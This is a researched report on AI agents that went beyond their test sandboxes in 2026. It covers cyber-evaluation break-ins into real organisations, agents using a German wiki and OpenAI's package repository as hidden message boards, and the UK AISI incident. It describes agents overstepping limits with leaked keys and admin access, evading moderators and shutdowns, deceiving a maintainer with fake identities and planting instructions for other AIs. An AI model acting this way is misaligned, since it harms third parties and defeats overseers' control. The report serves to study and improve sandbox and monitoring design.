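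Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes the correction that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their environment. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude used a path that was already open, though this made little difference to the organisations it broke into.

### How rare such runs are

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the real company whose name matched the fictional one. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company, but missed this one because the domain was little known. It gave the models the addresses of the simulated target in their instructions, and nearly all the models kept to those addresses. Irregular counted incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

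Even at a low rate per run, an incident becomes likely over enough runs. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, so an operator who read a few hundred transcripts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

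Irregular also wrote that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident. He is right, since each affected organisation has its own damage to repair. OpenAI and Meta models had also reached the public internet during Irregular's tests and broken into other organisations' systems. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, lists a case that did not involve Irregular, in which the Kimi K3 model used a sandbox misconfiguration to access outside resources.

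### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." It reasoned that the models had been given false information and had arguably acted sensibly on it. Anthropic also expressed "cautious optimism" because its most recent model had stopped once it identified the target as real.

Six weeks later, Anthropic published a different explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment still treats the open network as the immediate cause, but adds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were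 too strong, because they were based solely on what Claude said it believed.

By then Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its July search had missed. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent AI evaluator. Anthropic had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that few other developers could run such a search, which matters because duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

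The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, again in one of Irregular's environments. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times, and between those attempts it found the same way out as the research model, got administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information.

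Tasks that were impossible, or appeared to be, seem to have partly caused the incidents. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after losing its assigned target or failing to get the flag from it. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an option to end the task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

The main evidence of biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its steps. It took the year 2026 on the machines' clocks as proof that the environment was staged, and it decided that the security scanners that installed its package were scripted actors.

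Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. If a mistaken belief fully explained its behaviour, the signs short of that message should have changed what it did as well as what it said.

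Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it, and almost never checked this assumption. The research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the research model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also built two simulated tests to compare its models. In the first, a capture-the-flag task could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic reports how often, across 150 runs, a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system. The second test used coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

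| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag test | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates don't predict how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful capture-the-flag run, the model had also expressed a belief that the situation was at least partly fake, which was true in this test. The comparison between models is more useful, though Anthropic is cautious about the exact order. Mythos 5 stands out in the capture-the-flag test, and newer models are not uniformly better, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse there than Opus 4.6.

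Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but one likely contributor was that the released version had not been trained on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked the way. Anthropic had also trained a version with those tasks, but released the one without them because employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

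The September explanation is better supported than the July one because it rests on experiments as well as on the models' own statements. Its evidence is still limited, because the replays started partway through runs that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state gave only weak hints of hidden doubt. METR had agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

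The July view was still right about the network. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This matters more to a sandbox designer than the dispute over motives, because a closed network would have protected the outside organisations whether the models were deceived, biased or reckless. The models' faults matter when the isolation fails, and in these tests nobody noticed the failure for months.

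### Rules for evaluation partners

Anthropic admitted on 31 August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and said it also follows them internally.

By default, a cybersecurity evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's own API, with the API keys kept outside the environment. The partner should verify all this before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

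Keeping the keys outside the sandbox does not close the remaining network connection. The Cowork leak showed that a proxy on that connection also has to check whose key each request carries.

Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope and what the model may access on the network. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If someone misconfigures the network and leaves it open, an instruction still applies, but a claim that the model has no access becomes false, and the model may then conclude that whatever it finds is part of the simulation.

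Anthropic's September experiments partly support this wording. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. For Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the prompt, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an instruction given only at the start may have little effect by the time it is needed. Such an instruction is worth including, but it can't replace a closed network.

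Irregular counters that some evaluations lose their value without controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. That is a fair point about measurement, but such tests also run models without their usual safeguards where a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

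## Writing to outside websites through permitted web access

An agent that answers research questions has to read web pages, so its operator can't close the network completely. A common compromise is "read-only" access, in which a proxy lets the agent fetch pages but stops it from submitting anything. This is hard to enforce because fetching a page requires sending a request, and some websites save something when they receive one.

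### How a request to read can write

Browsers and other programs fetch web pages using HTTP, a set of rules for requests and replies. Each request has a method. Programs use GET to request a page and POST to submit data, such as a completed form. The HTTP standard classes GET as "safe", meaning that the sender is not asking the server to change anything. A proxy that allows GET requests and blocks POST requests therefore looks like a read-only filter.

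But a site's developers can ignore the standard, and on some old sites a GET request can save an edit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traces this to a programming library from the early web. The library passed along data from a link's address and data from a submitted form in the same way, so programs that relied on it treated following a link the same as pressing "save". Early versions of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites that Willison helped create, had a similar shortcut, and Django's developers removed the last form of it only in 2015.

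A filter that blocks POST also blocks some reading, because some sites use POST for searches that change nothing.

Even a server that follows the standard usually logs the addresses that visitors request, so an agent can store information on the server by putting it in an address. If the log is private, only the site's owner can read the information, but some sites publish their logs. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes an example at Vanderbilt University, which has a public page of visitor statistics. Agents that researchers link to OpenAI requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote their queries for crime data, and one person's access key, into the public log.

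If a single web address has room for 100 characters and each can be any of 64 symbols, it can carry up to 100 × log2 64 = 600 bits, more than the 512-bit encryption key in Millen's example.

### The message board on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published evidence that OpenAI's agents had used a German website as a message board. The site, DSEwiki, is a programmers' wiki whose pages visitors can edit. It was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents had permission to read the web but, with few exceptions, not to post to it.

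Willison's summary gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on another wiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DSEwiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages and start making backup copies |
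| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The agents left about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they had chosen for themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The number of agents can't be worked out from the number of names, since one agent could use several names and several could share one. Other sources give lower counts: ICTbusiness gives nearly 17,000 identified edits, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, gives more than 15,000. The 18,000 figure may include posts on other sites, because noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes those messages as spread over public wikis.

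The agents were answering timed questions, and their task included no instruction to work together. They left answers on the wiki so that others could finish before time ran out. They also built tools to measure when they were being shut down, and wrote instructions for agents that would arrive later. In some posts, they discussed how to get around the sandbox's restrictions, plant malicious code in the wiki's pages, and impersonate its moderators.

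Ars Technica thought the test probably measured hacking ability, whereas Willison describes it as a web research benchmark. Willison's account fits the posts better, because one backup page was named after a question about construction wages and related messages on other sites concerned cancer statistics in Iowa. So the agents that discussed how to get around their sandbox had been given an ordinary research task.

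Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents settled on the same obscure site. Willison suggests the agents may have learned to go there in training. If the models were being trained on these tasks, runs that used the wiki would have scored better, and training would have reinforced whatever led them there. The article from noze compares the wiki to a focal point, a meeting place that people choose separately because each expects the others to choose it. Both explanations could be true, since an agent that knew which old wikis accept edits through GET would have only a few sites to search.

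### Deleting the messages

The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Agents noticed this and made copies under names that would come last in the alphabet. One agent posted a notice saying that a deletion sweep seemed to be under way and which backup page to try if the current one was deleted.

Deleting messages left every agent able to write more, so at best it slowed them down. The surge of 16 June began two weeks after the first clean-up. Willison presumes that the activity stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. The burst in July suggests that some other runs could still write to outside websites.

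### What the proxy got wrong

Willison infers from the messages that the agents' web traffic went through a proxy with two flawed rules. It allowed GET requests to any site, and it allowed other requests only to a short list of approved domains.

The first rule allowed or blocked each request based on its HTTP method, not its effect. Willison calls the assumption that GET can't change data "quite naïve". Keeping the rule would have brought back the blocklist problem, because OpenAI would have had to find and block every site on the web that saves data in response to GET.

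The second rule relied on a name that the agent could set. An agent found that it controlled the settings its sandbox used to look up site names, so it could make a request to an unapproved site look like a request to an approved one. A proxy that does its own name lookups doesn't have this weakness. The list of approved sites was also broad, with one entry covering a whole cloud storage service. Willison wonders why the agents had permission to write there at all.

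The agent that posted this trick was trying to read data from a server that accepted queries only by POST, so the proxy had blocked a harmless search. An operator who blocks legitimate reading gives agents a reason to look for gaps, and any gap they find can also be used for writing.

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, the researchers wondered whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which kinds of software might accept writes through GET requests. Its list included early wikis, which led them to find the wiki. OpenAI could have asked the same question before relying on the filter.

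They then had three main pieces of evidence about who ran the agents:

- Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.
- About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses.
- The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki.

The names and the link to Azure are weak evidence, since anyone can pick a name and many other companies rent computers from Azure. The timing is stronger evidence, because an unrelated prankster would have had no reason to stop just after OpenAI took an interest. Still, the identification was an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it.

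The researchers could see only what the agents had posted, not their instructions, their actions elsewhere, or their chains of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it acts). They couldn't tell how many agents read a message without replying, or how often an answer from the wiki raised a score.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI had said nothing publicly about the wiki before the researchers' report. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Its unnamed sources said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely for such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's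 *Incident 1668*.

OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. According to Nolan, the company said in a statement that the episode was a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and promised its own framework within weeks. It did not say when it had learned of the activity.

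OpenAI has a point about the missing standard, at least in the United States, where no law required it to disclose the incident. But Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

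The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't tell the people affected. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DSEwiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him, according to an article carried by Euronext. A moderator who knew where the posts came from could have asked OpenAI to stop them.

OpenAI later made somewhat broader disclosures. In September it released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

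### More sites

Within hours of the report, volunteers began to find similar traces elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki's agents had used. By the following week, a volunteer group he belongs to had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

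Von Arx's group counted credible finds on 23 previously unreported sites, and Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found messages on at least ten. The two counts probably overlap. Most of the volunteers' finds consist of a handful of posts, and when the Axios article was published, nobody had traced most of the sites to a particular company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete.

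Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages while working on the Iowa cancer question. Byrd told Nolan that the new finds included activity before and after the period the original report covered.

DeGraff also found that agents had searched the web for accidentally published API keys and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was public and the keys were easy to obtain, so the agents got around a limit on automated access rather than breaking into a private database. But their requests would have appeared under the names of the keys' owners.

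### Writing with other people's keys

Exposed keys also allowed OpenAI's agents to write. OpenAI's research environment had a service called WebCache, which let some agents read internet content under central controls. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes two episodes from May 2026 in which agents used WebCache in ways the company had not intended.

On 13 May an agent needed a file that it couldn't find by searching. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked there, using an access token that somebody had left exposed on the web. The service treats whoever holds a token as the account's owner, so the agent was misusing someone else's account, though only to look for something.

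On 26 May other agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to send write requests. They created a repository, a place to store files on the site. One agent then used a token to set up a small web proxy there as a hosted application.

The proxy was potentially worse than the repository, because OpenAI's network controls might detect only traffic to Hugging Face even when the agent was visiting another site. An allowlist can be no stricter than the most permissive site on it, so including a site that runs visitors' programs makes the whole list very permissive.

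OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these writes to the July break-in and attributes them to an unrelated research workload. They happened two days after the first posts on DSEwiki, and agents were also leaving each other messages in an internal package repository that month. So agents working for the same company had found at least three places to write within a few weeks, and they did not need a flaw in the sandbox's separation from its host to use any of them.

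### The UK study with the internet left on

In the OpenAI cases, the operator meant to restrict what agents could do online, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for capture-the-flag challenges. AISI ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in total. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI also had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off.

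In 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to this one sustained effort, so the count of nine runs probably overstates how often Mythos 5 went out of bounds independently.

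In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The fake accounts were based on real people, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). When a bystander pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless and vouched for itself from a second account. The maintainer refused the change.

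Agents also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code by sending them files and messages. They planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. The agents didn't need to, because everything they did to outsiders went through a connection that AISI had opened. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a general security alarm flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

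AISI thinks its own set-up contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. AISI also did not explicitly tell agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs the agent went out of scope even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

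The rate of such behaviour depends heavily on the model, the difficulty of the task and what the network allows. Irregular reported fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 simulations, while AISI's figure was 8%. Neither figure is strong evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives agents internet access. Open access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

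### Unintended actions during ordinary tasks

AISI's agents were trying to hack something, which makes their attacks less surprising. The cases Anthropic published on 9 October 2026 mostly came from everyday work, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic found them by reviewing records of evaluations in which Claude was meant to have access to the live internet, and records of Claude's use inside the company.

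Anthropic groups the cases into four kinds. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, gives an example of each:

- **Running commands on someone else's server.** Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool that a university hosted, and the tool returned an error. The model used a flaw in the site's software to make the university's server run the calculation.
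- **Submitting a real form.** Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a police website.
- **Getting past a token or a fee.** Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly from the server.
- **Shortening addresses.** Several models used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit in the tool that fetched web pages.

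A link shortener saves the original address on its own server, so each use writes something to an outside site that others can read. The operator of one such service noticed the traffic and reported it to Anthropic.

The police tip had the most obvious potential for harm. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in the page's form as if it might have information about a killing. Fortune reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, almost twelve weeks later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

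The test involved using live web pages, so no filter failed. The operator had let a program choose pages at random and act on them, without separating pages where a false entry would do harm from the rest.

Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and thinks that clearer prompts about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some cases. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and classifiers, which are programs that screen what a model does. Anthropic will keep live internet access off in its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring controls work.

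### What it costs to replace live access

Stored copies of web pages let an agent read the web while protecting outside sites well. The operator collects the pages before a run and serves them from inside its own network, so the agent's requests never reach the original sites. An agent could fill in a stored copy of the police form, but the police would receive nothing. If the cache instead fetches missing pages on demand, the agent's request still causes traffic to an outside server. OpenAI's WebCache evidently passed on live requests, since agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face.

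The drawback of using stored pages is that nobody can predict every page an agent will want. A test with a fixed set of questions is manageable, because the operator can store the pages with the answers and many irrelevant ones. A searchable database is harder, since it can produce a different page for every query. Stored pages also go out of date, and searching a small collection is easier than searching the real web. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic used the live internet partly because other developers run the public web-search benchmarks that way, so scores from stored pages would not be comparable.

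An agent limited to approved sites still gets current information, and its operator can check each site in advance. This limit suits a coding agent that needs the documentation for a few libraries better than a research agent whose answer could be on any site. The operator has to check whether a site's content is safe to read and whether the site accepts contributions, runs visitors' programs or publishes its logs. These checks would rule out unrestricted access to GitHub and Hugging Face, which agents often need to use. A credential check like the one Anthropic added after the Cowork leak would have stopped the writes of 26 May, but not the edits to DSEwiki, which needed no stolen key.

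Switching off all live web access is the simplest rule to enforce, and it removes this route for writing to outside sites. But it also makes cyber tests less realistic, as Irregular warned. To limit that loss of realism, AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. The drawback is greater for products, because many people use agents to search the web.

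Monitoring can reduce the risk when agents need live web access, but it has to look for misuse of permitted access. The classifier that Anthropic announced in August blocks attempts to escape a test environment and flags models that unexpectedly obtain internet access. On a narrow reading, an agent that posts to a wiki through an approved connection has neither attempted to escape nor unexpectedly obtained access. An unusual volume of requests might be a better signal. The agents on DSEwiki made about 13,000 edits in a week to a site that had received about 20 in ten years, and all of that traffic should have been visible in the proxy's records.

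Stored pages seem the better default for most evaluations, because live access can harm strangers, whereas the operator bears the loss of realism from stored pages. Cyber tests that depend on real websites are the hardest case. For these, an operator could supply the tools in advance and build imitations of the sites that agents are likely to misuse, including a code-sharing site with simulated maintainers. With such a site, AISI could have observed the same attempt at deception without involving a real person.

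## Shared services as a channel between isolated agents

An agent with no web access usually still needs something from outside its sandbox, such as software packages. Operators tend to connect every sandbox to one internal server for this, because a separate server for each would take more storage and effort. This server is a shared service, a system that several sandboxes use. If one agent can change something on it and another can see the change, the two can communicate even though their sandboxes aren't directly connected.

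### How a shared service connects sandboxes

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, each in its own microVM, behind a firewall that blocks all traffic between them. The operator then gives them all access to one package repository that accepts uploads. Any agent can now leave a file there for any other without breaching the firewall or escaping its microVM, so the number of pairs that can communicate rises from zero to 499,500 (1,000 × 999 / 2).

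The repository now works as a storage channel, so Lampson's rule of transitivity applies to it.

Package repositories often become a channel between isolated agents because many sandboxes connect to them and developers use them to publish packages as well as fetch them.

A cache lets one user's download save time for the next user, so some sharing is unavoidable. If it fetches missing items on demand, even a read request changes what it holds. When agents can read a log, any action the log records can carry a message. The public visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University worked this way.

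Agents can start communicating through a shared service without anyone intending it. *An Accidental Blackboard*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes coding agents that began using a team's code repository as a blackboard, a place where several programs post partial results for one another. The team traced this behavior to a single prompt and doubted that it could reliably reproduce it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an experiment with agents in simulated worlds, early runs had no sandbox, and agents came across parallel runs by accident and started interacting with them. The researchers fixed this by giving each agent its own view of the file system.

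### The message board in OpenAI's package repository

OpenAI's research environment used JFrog's Artifactory as its internal package repository. The first stray file that OpenAI has found there dates from 20 April 2026. OpenAI doesn't explain that file, but it does explain a similar one from 8 May. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for another way, the agent tried to reach the internet through the repository. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

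On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the repository asking for a copy. The note was the first message on what became a message board.

Other agents that were probing the repository found such notes the next day and began to add their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for installing packages, and those credentials also let them store files, although OpenAI's timeline calls them "reader" credentials. By 17 June agents were also coordinating on a second installation of the software, and by the end of the month they were sharing passwords and the results of commands.

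The agents' traffic took the repository down late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to it, and the agents turned out to be responsible. Over 5 and 6 July the company removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. It also switched to a fresh installation, which erased the old messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

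These fixes addressed the break-in but not the channel. The people leading the response had not yet understood how significant the channel was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were posting messages again on 8 July. In May they had written notes as the contents of files, but now they used metadata, the descriptive information that a repository keeps about the items it stores. A check of file contents alone would have missed these notes. METR read a transcript from 26 June in which agents were already posting in another kind of metadata.

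Removing the shared credentials did not prevent this because, as METR found, agents could post messages to the repository with only the permissions needed to install packages.

Agents discovered the channel independently at least twice that day. Some were already exchanging messages when another agent, unaware of them and looking for a way to cheat on its task, discovered that it could leave entries in the repository's cache. Hours later it decided the task was impossible and used an entry to ask for help. Within three hours of that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main board.

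The agents soon developed conventions for addressing one another, sharing files and claiming jobs. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, but METR also found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What METR counted, and how

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 90% of the transcripts from agents that used the main board came from an internal research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

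OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the same tests, so most never joined. If that means at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% participated. Among the messages METR could classify, about 37,000 shared information or ideas and about 19,000 asked for something.

Some agents learned about the others before anyone had posted a message, because the repository showed which packages other users were fetching. METR understands that the software was not built to keep users' activity separate.

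To check how complete their transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model search for the agent that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 and a probable author for six more. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the repository in this period. The totals are probably close to the truth, although they exclude some files that agents passed through outside services.

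METR's account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could. It made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. The model had also taken part in the message board, and METR couldn't rule out that some of its analysis was misleading.

OpenAI supplied all the data and could remove non-public information before publication. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigation covers almost nothing before 7 July, so the history of the board in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI's account.

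### Unsolved tasks and long runs

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular software vulnerability. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved, since (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

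Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the 22% of tasks left unsolved. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that models got some correct answers by other means. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent obtained its answer.

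Participation also rose with reasoning effort, which sets how much reasoning an agent can do on a task. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI gave some agents far larger allowances than its products offer. It found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board.

Difficulty and effort are hard to separate in these figures, because an agent that can't solve its task will tend to use more of its allowance. An operator could remove broken tasks, but it's often difficult to prove that a vulnerability can't be exploited. Shortening runs is another option, but short runs would underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. The operator could also let agents report, without penalty, that a task seems impossible. In Anthropic's replays, a model with that option gave up within four turns, which suggests this would help.

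### How training reinforced improvised communication

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. A model can start a few helper agents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. When OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning from training, it found rare cases in which agents communicated through other systems while this tool was switched off.

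These cases often began when an agent wrote a note into shared infrastructure, either as a memory aid or to test how something worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present and used the same service to ask for answers. If getting answers from other agents raised an agent's score, training would have reinforced looking for them, as may also have happened with the German wiki. OpenAI confirms that training did reinforce the use of improvised channels in some models, including the model behind most of the July activity.

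In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they were not supposed to have, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would have shown little change.

OpenAI believes that the models learned from the official tool that cooperation is useful, and then generalised from it. This is plausible, especially as OpenAI had trained the research model partly to be more persistent and better at cooperating. Some of that model's training also took place while the first message board was running. However, METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation has not yet been independently checked.

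### Is communication itself the problem?

OpenAI holds that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic", though it can create risk. Other developers also rely on it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an unnamed AI lab whose product, by design, lets parallel agents in separate sandboxes share findings and code. The lab also recognises the risk that agents might communicate to get around restrictions on each agent.

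Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* that improvised channels help agents form an "ad hoc collective" and could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals of their own. He cites OpenAI's package repository and the German wiki as examples of this danger.

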